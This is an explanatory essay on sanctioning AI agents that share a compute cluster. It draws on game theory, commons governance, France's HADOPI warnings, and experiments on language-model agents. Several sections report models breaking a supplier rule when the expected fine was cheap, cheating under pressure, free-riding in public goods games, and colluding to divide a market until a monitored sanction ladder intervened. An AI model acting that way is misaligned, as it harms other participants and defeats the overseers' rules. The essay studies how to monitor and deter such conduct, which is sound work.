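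Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) that partners who respond to each signal as it arrives may be unable to cooperate, even when they could by waiting and judging several together. If the operator judged each minute's draw separately, with the alarm at two standard deviations and independent errors, an agent would gain only a sixtieth as much from a minute of overuse as from an hour. But a minute of overuse would also barely change the reading, so p would be only 1.35 times a. Under the smallest sanction that deters, an honest agent would lose about 29 an hour to mistaken punishments. If those punishments are suspensions, the companies would be better off with no agreement.

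Pooling has the opposite effect. Suppose the operator imposes a sanction only when both hourly readings in a pair exceed 70. The honest agent again loses about 1.7, but over two hours, so its hourly loss halves. However, the sanction has to be about 3,200, which is 44 times as large. The agent also must not learn the first reading before it chooses its second schedule, since after a first reading below 70 it can overschedule in the second hour without risk. An agent on the cluster can see how long its own jobs took, so the operator could not count on the full benefit.

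### When the monitor chooses how often to check

These calculations assume that the monitor always does its job. But a monitor may prefer to skip some checks if each one uses its own resources. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, originally for arms control, as "inspection games".

Suppose checking an agent's scheduling files costs the operator 6 and always reveals the truth. The fine is 100, and 30 of that compensates the other companies. The operator counts those companies' losses as its own.

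| | Operator checks | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent schedules 50 | agent 0, operator −6 | agent 0, operator 0 |
| Agent schedules 60 | agent −90, operator −6 | agent 10, operator −30 |

If the agent always complied, the operator would stop checking, and the agent would then overschedule. If the operator always checked, the agent would comply, and the checks would be pointless. In the only equilibrium, both act at random. The operator checks 10 per cent of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between complying and overscheduling because 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. The agent overschedules 20 per cent of the time, which leaves the operator indifferent between checking and not checking because 0.2 × 30 = 6.

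If the companies double the fine to 200, the operator needs to check only 5 per cent of the time, but the agent still overschedules 20 per cent of the time. The rate of deviation in this equilibrium depends only on the cost of checking and the harm, so the heavier fine doesn't reduce deviation or save the operator money.

The operator does much better if it commits beforehand to checking slightly more than 10 per cent of hours, whatever happens. Overscheduling is then no longer profitable, and the operator's costs fall from 6 an hour to about 0.6. Once it has committed, a heavier fine helps because it reduces the number of checks the operator has to promise. If it checked one hour in fifty, the fine would have to be at least 500. The operator needs some outside support to keep its promise, since it will be tempted to stop checking when it sees only compliance. For example, a public random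 draw could select the hours, and the companies could confirm afterwards that the checks took place.

### Do language models respond to sanctions?

All these results assume that participants weigh gains against expected losses. Much of the evidence on language models comes from public goods games, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes.

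*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each. In every round, each copy chose between a group without sanctions and one where members could spend a token to raise another member's payoff by one or lower it by three. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

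| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models generally contributed less, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its endowment or less in 69 per cent of cases. Its explanation was that nothing enforces cooperation in a group without sanctions, so contributing nothing maximises its payoff. This behaviour is bad for cooperation among agents left to themselves, but it is what the deterrence condition predicts when a participant faces no sanction. The experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own group and the more cooperative models may have preferred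 the one with sanctions. All these models are also well over a year old.

Studies that add punishment to the game find that it fails to raise models' contributions or lowers them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5. Adding a punishment stage lowered the models' last-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it raises human contributions by about 12. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the highest contributors, though this pattern was unstable. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, across eleven models, contributions fell furthest for those that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

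Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a simulated market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents under eight arrangements, once each. When agents could pay to punish one another, honest agents earned 685 over the run, against 1,209 with no mechanism. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents that left the punishing to others, but if nobody punished, earnings should have stayed near 1,209. The gap was already there in the first 50 rounds, before the experimenters added any hostile agents, so it seems more likely that punishment, or the fear of it, was destroying value. An outside regulator with automatic penalties did slightly better than no mechanism, at 1,288.

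Agents also seem disinclined to design peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs and often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the system would administer. The cluster also uses an outside operator, so how agents respond to fines from an operator matters more here than failures of peer punishment.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, eleven models complied at least 96 per cent of the time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3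 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent in Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini returned to 100 per cent.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after a day-care centre introduced a fine. An expected fine of less than $2,400 is cheaper than obeying, so the models that broke the rule had worked out the incentive correctly. Deterrence theory can't explain why they had obeyed when there was no fine at all. A sanction below the deterrent level can therefore be worse for a regime than none. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompts of models that react this way. That may work for a company instructing its own agent, but a coordination regime has to publish its penalties, so it needs to set them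 high enough to deter. The experiment changed the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Other evidence is mixed. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) varied the severity and probability of a possible harm. Greater severity raised the share of cases in which o3 inspected for safety problems from 15 to 89 per cent, whereas changes in probability moved no model's rate by more than 21 points. If agents treated sanctions the same way, rare, heavy fines would deter them better than they deter people, but the harms in this study fell on others, not on the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by models, argues the reverse, that certainty of detection deters and an announced sanction does not. DeepSeek and Qwen models, which most often cited deterrence when they refused to cheat,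 showed no response to the study's cue. In the same study, repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent among the three models that cheated. This result is exploratory, but it is a reason to worry about relying on stern warnings.

Fines can also fail because the agent cannot follow the rule. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. Without a comparison run that had no fines, it is unclear whether the fines deterred the better models or those models were just more careful. Still, replacing an agent that keeps incurring fines would probably be more effective than fining it more.

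### Agent, developer or owner

A fine changes an agent's conduct only if the agent learns of it and takes it into account when deciding what to do. A deployed model does not normally learn from its losses, so an agent that costs its owner 74 today will behave the same way tomorrow unless somebody changes its instructions, memory or model. The training penalties that Idowu and colleagues propose can change later behaviour, but only somebody with access to the model's training can apply them. Exclusion limits the harm an agent can do even if the agent is indifferent to being excluded.

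The owner is the better target for a fine, since it has money to lose and makes most of the decisions that affect compliance. In the purchasing experiment, a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An instruction to obey the law whatever users asked raised compliance by 76 percentage points in Grok 4.1 Fast but only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash. The choice of model also mattered in the basic tests, where compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across models.

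The main objection to fining owners is that an owner often rents its model and can't repair a defect inside it. The developer can repair the defect and can see the same failure across many customers. If one flaw makes all twenty agents overschedule, each owner pays only for its own agent, and none may have enough at stake to investigate. But the developer has usually not signed the cluster agreement, and if it paid for every overrun, owners would have little reason to choose or instruct their agents carefully. It is more practical for the owner to pay the fine and then recover the money under its contract with the developer when reasonable testing would have found the defect. The operator should also take a deposit at least as large as the heaviest fine it intends to impose, because an owner could otherwise register its agent through a company with no assets.

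## Why responses rise in steps, and how a participant returns to good standing

The cluster operator could answer every alarm with the same fine, as long as the fine is large enough to deter. Many human regimes instead use a sanction ladder, an ordered series of responses from mild to severe, with rules for moving up and down. The first response is often only a warning, which by itself carries no penalty.

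Depending on the regime, responses can rise with the strength of the evidence, the size of the breach, or the number of earlier breaches. Each approach has its own justification.

### Waiting for stronger evidence

A single alarm is weak evidence of deviation, and further alarms strengthen that evidence. Heavier sanctions do more harm when they are mistaken. If these claims are true, the operator should hold back heavy sanctions until the evidence is strong.

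With the same hourly alarm at 70, if one agent in twenty schedules 60 units every hour, the odds that a particular agent is the deviator start at 1 to 19. Each alarm multiplies those odds by about seven.

| Alarms in consecutive hours | Chance that the agent is deviating | Heaviest response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14 |
| 2 | 72% | 36 |
| 3 | 95% | 190 |

The last column is based on the companies accepting an average loss of 10 to innocent agents each time the operator responds. The heaviest response they will accept is then 10/(1 − P), where P is the chance that the agent is deviating. This limit rises with P, even though the tolerance for mistakes stays fixed.

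The strength of the evidence from two alarms depends on their spacing. If the second alarm comes a full day after the first, the 23 hours without an alarm are evidence against overscheduling. The chance that the agent has been overscheduling throughout is then about 8 per cent, lower than after a single alarm. The second alarm also adds less evidence than the table indicates if readings in neighbouring hours are correlated.

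Waiting for evidence gives the deviator more time. An agent that schedules 60 sets off its first hourly alarm after about six hours on average, but it takes 46 hours to set off two in a row and more than twelve days to set off three in a row. By then it has gained about 3,000, and the other companies have lost nearly 9,000. Counting CUSUM alarms is much faster. With the threshold at 50 and the sum reset to zero after each alarm, the same agent reaches its third alarm in about 31 hours. An honest agent that has just had one false alarm has about a 1 in 800 chance of having two more in the next two days.

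No ladder of this kind helps when a single act does all the harm. If an agent deletes another company's files, there will be no second or third alarm to wait for. The agreement should allow a severe response to such an act the first time, provided that the evidence is direct, such as a signed job log containing the command. (A provisional hold can limit the damage while the operator checks.)

### A reason to stop at a small breach

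Some participants will break a rule whatever the penalty, but they can often choose how badly to break it. The difference between the penalties for minor and serious violations influences that choice. George Stigler called this effect marginal deterrence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). For example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing any amount may as well steal five thousand dollars as five.

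The idea is much older than the name. Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* credits it to Cesare Beccaria, writing in the eighteenth century, but a character in More's *Utopia* (1516) had already objected that hanging thieves gives a thief a reason to kill the witness. Similarly, a company in the cluster that faces exclusion for one overrun has nothing more to lose by falsifying its job log to hide the overrun.

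A low flat fine also fails to deter large deviations. A fine of 74 for each hourly alarm above 70 is just enough to deter an agent from scheduling 60 units. But if each extra unit is worth 1, an agent that schedules 150 units for an hour is certain to set off the alarm, yet gains 100 and pays only 74. Once detection is certain, the expected sanction can rise only if the fine does. The operator could solve this by making the fine increase with the meter reading.

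Making the flat fine so large that no overrun is profitable would work only if every breach were a calculated choice. A company whose agent had already overrun by accident would have no reason to report it. A company with an urgent enough deadline might overrun anyway, and would then have no reason to keep the overrun small.

Grading also has a drawback. The operator has to lower the penalty for small breaches to leave room for heavier penalties for serious ones, so some agents will commit small breaches that a heavier penalty would have prevented. Mookherjee and Png (1994) accept this tradeoff in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*. In their model, an enforcer monitors all levels of an activity at the same rate but can vary the punishment. They find that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

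On the cluster, this might mean ignoring overruns of up to 2 units. If all twenty agents used that allowance and the harm is proportional, each would lose about 4 an hour. The companies could prevent this loss by setting the formal limit at 48, so that an agent using the whole allowance schedules 50.

### Keeping occasional offenders in the regime

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom argued that members follow the rules partly because they think the rules are fair and believe that most others follow them. Margaret Levi had called this quasi-voluntary compliance. When a first offence brings a small penalty, the offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that monitoring works. A large penalty may turn a member who slipped once in a bad year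 against the rules. In some of the Japanese villages Ostrom describes, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand cash and sake. Persistent offenders risked ostracism and, eventually, banishment.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a similar argument about business regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warning letters and penalties above it, and the loss of a licence at the top. Firms differ in their motives, and a regulator cannot tell in advance which ones will respond to persuasion. If it begins with punishment, it loses the goodwill of firms that would have cooperated. Persuasion works as a first step because firms know the regulator can impose penalties if it fails.

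A regime that starts with its most severe response loses honest agents to false alarms. In the cluster, with the CUSUM threshold at 50, an honest agent has a false alarm every 39 days on average. If the operator excluded an agent after one alarm, half the honest agents would be gone in about 27 days.

In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, a theoretical study by Iwasa and Lee (2013), the main condition is that people differ. The cluster helps show why this matters. Suppose most overruns come from companies that will fix the fault once they hear about it, and a few come from a company that overschedules whenever it benefits from doing so. A warning corrects the first kind of company with almost no harm to it, while the second kind keeps overscheduling and so can be identified. If all twenty companies were the same, a warning would not distinguish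 between them, and there would be less reason to start with one.

The obvious objection is that leaving a first breach unpunished encourages every agent to commit one. An agent that overschedules until its first CUSUM alarm and then stops gains about 100 and receives only a warning. If all twenty agents did this at once, each would lose about 200 instead.

However, a mild sanction need not let the deviator keep its gain. If each participant pays for the harm its overruns cause, whatever the reason for them, the agent that gained 100 owes 300. The operator can wait until the job logs confirm the overrun and then charge for all of it. The first step of the ladder would then add only a small penalty to that charge. But when the harm is hard to value or the company can't pay, the first step itself has to be a stronger deterrent.

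### Ostrom's principles and the evidence from commons

Graduated sanctions are the fifth of Ostrom's eight design principles, which long-lived commons seemed to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two.

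| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
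| 4A. Active monitoring | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4B. Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Graduated sanctions were about twice as common in the successes as in the failures, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported significance level of 0.019 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.023. But the association with success is among the weaker ones in the table, and much weaker than that for monitors who answer to the users.

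The evidence from these 77 cases also can't show that rising sanctions work better than flat ones, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had no working sanctions at all. Only 36 of the cases had enough information to count. Cox and colleagues describe three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. The direction of causation is also uncertain. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards and imposed fines when a forest was already in trouble. Some critics think that sanctions matter less than social ties. In a district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

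Graduated sanctions seem to have been rare in the written rules of Europe's historical commons. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined centuries of rule-making in 24 commons chosen for their longevity. The ratio of graduated sanctions was 0.07 in the Netherlands, 0.01 in Spain and zero in England. More than half the rules in the Netherlands and Spain had no sanction attached. Spanish commons more often varied the penalty with the circumstances, such as whether the offence happened at night or who had committed it.

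The Dutch ladders that did exist were simple. In 1806, the commoners of Raalterwoold set the fine for collecting manure at 2 guilders for a first offence, 6 for a second, and 12 for each later one. In Coevorden, anyone who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder and had eight days to get them branded. A second failure cost another daalder, and after that the authorities confiscated the animals. De Moor and colleagues conclude that commoners kept such ladders mainly for immediate threats to the resource.

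This is good evidence that a commons can last without a written ladder of penalties. It is weaker evidence against mild first responses, because archives would not record a quiet word from a neighbour, and officials may not have collected every fine in full. All 24 commons also lasted a long time, so the study has no failures to compare them with.

The most direct comparison of graduated and strict punishment comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), participants drew on a shared resource under one of two systems. Under graduated sanctioning, the punishment depended on how often the offender had defected before, while the alternative was strict from the start. The experimenters imposed a system on some groups and let others choose. Graduated sanctioning did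 better in the long term, and the results partly supported letting groups choose. Because the experiment compares two working systems of punishment, it is better evidence on the value of steps than the field cases are, although laboratory participants lack the long histories with one another that commoners have.

### France's warnings against file sharing

France has tried graduated response on a national scale. From October 2010, an authority called HADOPI sent an email to internet subscribers when rights holders reported illegal file sharing from their connections. A repeat within six months brought a second email and a letter that the subscriber had to sign for. Another repeat within a year could lead to court and a fine of up to €1,500. Until July 2013, a court could also suspend the subscriber's internet connection. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower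 house of parliament, gives the counts up to 1 September 2014.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 3,500,503 | |
| Second notice | 359,092 | 10.3% |
| Third-stage file | 1,502 | 0.4% |
| File sent to the courts | 116 | 7.7% |

Jean Berbinau and Patrick Waelbroeck point out, as Edition Multimédia (2017) reports, that a second notice depends on detecting the same subscriber again, which is partly a matter of chance. The 10 per cent rate of second notices therefore does not show that nine in ten people stopped after one email. If HADOPI had a one in ten chance of catching someone who carried on exactly as before, the rate would be 10 per cent even if nobody had changed their behaviour. If the chance was one in two, about 20 per cent carried on. The figure also includes people who had only just received their first notice, since HADOPI sent more than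 a third of the notices in the year to June 2014.

The chance of detection may well have been low. At an earlier count, the authority had received more than 43 million referrals and sent 1,244,000 first notices.

HADOPI rarely reached the last step, sending the courts one file for every 30,000 first notices. Even if every case had ended in the maximum fine, the average would have been about five cents per person warned. If the notices did change behaviour, fear of that fine can hardly explain it. Hadopi's *Réponse graduée* (2018) offers a different explanation, that most recipients come to realise that they or people close to them are infringing copyright. For example, a parent who learns what a teenager has been downloading may intervene without any further threat.

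HADOPI has since merged into Arcom, the media regulator. Arcom (2025) calls the procedure costly but a unique teaching tool, and cites an 80 per cent fall in the use of peer-to-peer file sharing. Piracy Monitor's *France* counts 8.3 million users in 2009 and 1.3 million in 2025, and describes the country's anti-piracy measures as "at least partially responsible". But over those years many people moved to streaming and direct downloads, which the notices did not cover, and Arcom acknowledges that overall piracy remains high. The French record shows that a regime can warn millions of people while punishing very few, but it gives little idea of how many people stopped pirating because of the warnings.

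### How one mistake starts a feud

Mistakes do more damage when participants punish one another directly. Suppose two companies, A and B, share a small cluster. If one overschedules, it gains 10 and the other loses 30; if both do, each loses 20. Both play tit for tat, so each starts by scheduling 50 and then copies what the other appeared to do in the previous hour. In hour 2, B's meter wrongly shows that A scheduled 60.

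| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A schedules | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| B schedules | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

B retaliates in hour 3 for something that never happened, A retaliates for that in hour 4, and they keep alternating. Each loses an average of 10 an hour. Another misreading may end the retaliation, or it may lead both companies to overschedule at once. If the meters err equally often in both directions, each company still loses an average of 10 an hour in the long run, however rare the errors are.

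Generosity can end the feud. If each company ignores an apparent overrun half the time, a mistake leads to one retaliation on average. But too much generosity invites exploitation. A company that overschedules gains 10 now and loses 30 in the next hour if the other company retaliates, so if the other company ignores more than two-thirds of overruns, overscheduling gains more than it loses on average.

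Contrition restores cooperation when the company at fault knows it is at fault. Suppose A really did draw too much in hour 2 because a job ran twice. B retaliates in hour 3, A accepts this without retaliating, and by hour 4 both are back at 50. Robert Sugden described the rule in the 1980s in terms of "good standing". A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating while the other player punishes it. A player that punishes another in bad standing keeps its own good standing.

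Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared these remedies in a computer tournament with random errors in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). Generous tit for tat did very well against strategies that had not adapted to errors. When the other strategies had adapted, contrite tit for tat did better still because it restored cooperation quickly without being open to exploitation.

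Their errors were mistakes in carrying out a choice, like the job that ran twice. Contrition doesn't correct the misreading in the table, because A has done nothing wrong and doesn't know that B thinks it has. Publishing the readings would at least let A see what B believes and dispute it.

An outside operator removes most of this danger, because the companies do not need to punish one another. A feud could still begin if a company treated a sanction as a breach of the agreement and overscheduled in protest. The agreement should therefore state that an authorised sanction is not a deviation, and that a company that accepts one can return to good standing.

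### Appeals

An appeal is useful only if it brings in new evidence. Rechecking the same meter reading will not distinguish a long-running job from an overrun, but the job log may. Suppose checking the log overturns 80 per cent of mistaken fines and 10 per cent of correct ones. With the hourly alarm at 70, the fine needed for deterrence falls only slightly, from 74 to 72, but the honest agent's average loss falls from 1.7 an hour to 0.3.

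The difficulty is the number of cases, since twenty honest agents set off that alarm about 11 times a day. The operator could hear appeals against fines and restrictions promptly, and let companies contest a warning only if it is later used to justify a heavier response. A small fee, refunded when the appeal succeeds, would discourage appeals made only to gain time.

Ostrom's sixth principle calls for quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes, including appeals. Cox and colleagues cite Chilika Lake in India, where fishing communities had no effective way to settle a conflict with newcomers. In 1999 the conflict turned violent and four people were shot. Even a warning can create a demand for review. A French deputy, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, raised cases of mixed-up internet addresses and shared wifi codes, and asked how HADOPI handled complaints from users who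 had acted in good faith.

### When a record should expire

If alarms stay on the record permanently and the third one leads to exclusion, the operator will eventually exclude every honest agent. Letting old alarms expire prevents this, but a deviator can then use up one warning, wait for it to expire and start again. The figures below assume a CUSUM threshold of 50, false alarms that arrive at random, and a ladder whose first step is only a warning.

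| Alarms expire after | Average time before an honest agent has three on record | Gain per hour from using one warning in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | nearly 90 years | 1.7 |
| 7 days | about 8 years | 0.6 |
| 30 days | about 11 months | 0.1 |
| never | 117 days | none after the first |

Seven days seems reasonable for one agent, but with twenty honest agents the operator would still wrongly exclude one about every five months, so it would be better to require other evidence before exclusion. The operator can also keep expired alarms in a separate record that does not count towards the next step but would reveal an agent with an alarm every eight days. An honest agent would hardly ever produce that pattern for long.

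### Repairing the damage

An agent that has taken 100 extra units can return them by scheduling 40 units an hour for ten hours. If lighter use helps the others as much as heavier use hurt them, they get back the 300 they lost, and the agent gives up the 100 it gained. Repair in kind therefore leaves the deviator no worse off than if it had complied, so a deliberate breach also needs a sanction. Repair may also not fully compensate the victims. Delays tend to grow faster as a cluster approaches capacity, so lighter use probably relieves less delay than the overrun caused, and a job that missed its deadline stays late.

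The company also has to fix whatever caused the overrun, because a suspension that ends on a fixed date can return the same faulty agent to the cluster. Under the Coevorden rule, the owner had eight days to brand the animals and faced a higher penalty if he did not. The operator could likewise make the company's return depend on a repair, ending the suspension early once the company had found the duplicated job, corrected the software and shown that it passed a test.

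If the operator initially thinks a returning agent is as likely to schedule 60 as 50, and the agent is in fact compliant, the operator will usually be 95 per cent sure of this after about seven hours of readings. But an agent that knows it is on probation can behave well for that long, so after a deliberate breach the operator should continue random inspections for much longer and restore the company's full allowance in stages.

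## Sanction ladders run by software

A program can run most of a sanction ladder on its own. It can store each participant's standing, count alarms, let old ones expire, and impose or lift a restriction when the agreed conditions hold. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language for norms so that sanctions have their own rules. In its example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, a separate rule checks whether she is in an emergency and, if she isn't, creates a fine. Another agent, Bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine, and faces removal from the system if he doesn't. Because the sanction rule is separate from the norm, the response to the same breach can vary with the circumstances.

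The model behind their language divides enforcement into five jobs: detecting relevant actions, judging them and choosing a sanction, applying that sanction, checking whether it changed behaviour, and revising the rules. In the two ladders that follow, one from a laboratory market and one from the Ethereum blockchain, software does the first three jobs and people do the other two.

### A market with a ladder

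In their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired language models as rival firms that sold the same two products. In each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product fell as combined output rose (a Cournot market). One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The models could not message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes from round to round.

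The design copies a study by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which language models learned to divide the market, each taking over the product it made more cheaply. Some specialisation is normal even when firms compete. With that study's demand figures, a competing firm would put about 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product and earn $1,444 a round. If each firm made only its cheaper product and limited output to the most profitable level, each would earn $1,800.

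The experiment compared three regimes. In the first there were no rules. In the second, every prompt included a fixed text that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program ran a public sanction ladder and gave each firm a notice every round with its own standing and its rival's. The program used no language model. It watched for four signals:

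- firms sharply changing their output in the same direction in the same round;
- firms' outputs of a product staying unusually close together for several rounds;
- one firm holding an unusually large share of a product's sales;
- a firm concentrating its output in one product.

| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | a public notice, with no charge | expires after a set time |
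| Fine | 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200 | credits, or a sustained return to normal output |
| Suspension | no production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | expires after a set time |

A firm earned a credit by meeting the conditions for recovery in two consecutive rounds, and could hold up to three. Credits lost their value over ten rounds, and spending one lowered the firm's fine by one step. The ladder gave no relief while one firm held more than about 77 per cent of the market for either product.

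Even the lowest fine would deter full market division if the firm paid it every round, since 65 per cent of $1,800 is only $1,170. At the highest rate, a fine in one round in five would be enough.

### What happened to collusion

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded each run by how far its market structure departed from the competitive benchmark. The second column below gives the grade thresholds as the share of a firm's output that went into one product. A run could also reach a grade if one firm dominated a product's sales.

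| Grade of collusion | Share of output in one product | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | above 64% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | above 67% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | above 74% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | above 84% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The average grade was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the prohibition and 1.82 with the ladder. All six pairings did better under the ladder. The prohibition lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Each of these four averages comes from only 15 runs, so chance could explain either change.

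The ladder issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and the first sanction in a run took effect around the fifth round on average. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24. There were only 12 suspensions, because the software rejected another 244 requests for suspension when the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Requiring lasting signs suits a market with two firms, where suspending one gives the other a monopoly.

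### Which part of the ladder did the work

Besides the threat of a fine, firms under the ladder received notices with an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the clean rounds they still needed. The fixed prohibition gave no such feedback. One notice from round 25 stated that a firm was paying penalties at 100 per cent of profits, although it dated the firm's most recent penalty to round 11. This statement might have changed a model's behaviour even if the fines had stopped. The experiment had no group that received notices without fines, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

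The prohibition was also a weak example of a written rule, because it told each firm to compete by maximising its own profit without saying how much specialisation was too much. But in Abdullah X's experiment, a detailed rule about a restricted file stopped all violations, and most of the models tested by Okamoto and colleagues obeyed a plain command about certified suppliers. Those rules prohibited acts that an agent could recognise immediately. The market result is good evidence that a vague prohibition fails when breaking it is profitable, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that written prohibitions in general do not reliably bind agents under such pressure.

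Some of the sanctions may have been mistakes. Of the 90 runs under the ladder, 81 saw at least one warning, fine or suspension, so at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with only mild collusion must have had some enforcement. The sanctions may have corrected these firms, or the firms may never have colluded. The researchers say they set the thresholds to keep false positives low, but the main results give no false-positive rate. They could measure one by running the detector on firms programmed to compete. The second signal would need particular care, because competing firms with equal costs would settle on equal outputs and stay there.

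A larger problem is that the grades measure how the firms divided the products, and two of the four signals measure nearly the same thing, while buyers care more about prices. In Lin and colleagues' study, each firm often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which counts as severe collusion. But the total would then be 85 units of each product, compared with 73 under standard competition, so buyers would pay $57.50 per unit instead of $63.33.

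The profits also leave the harm in doubt. Two competing firms would together earn $2,889 a round, or $72,225 over 25 rounds, the minimum length of a run. Without rules, the firms earned an average of $79,829 per run. That is at most about 11 per cent above the competitive level, and it is below that level if the runs lasted 28 rounds or more. The paper seems to get its figure for excess profit, 26.63, by dividing the profit of a whole run by the competitive profit of a single round. The ladder clearly reduced market division, but it may not have lowered prices.

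The effective sample is smaller than 90 runs per regime, because runs of the same pairing share models and prompts. A stricter test in the paper treats the six pairings as the units and gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest that six pairings can produce. The pairings also overlap, since they combine only three models, all older and smaller than today's best. The researchers chose the ladder's settings in pilot runs of the same market and fixed them before the main runs, but a ladder without such tuning might do worse elsewhere.

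### Ethereum's penalties

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. Participants called validators deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency. They take turns proposing blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. The network's software automatically deducts penalties from these deposits, so the sanction ladder imposes real financial losses without an official having to approve each case.

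The mildest penalties are the small charges a validator pays for most votes that are missing, late or wrong, as the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) describes. The software treats these as ordinary failures, and no number of them leads to expulsion for misconduct.

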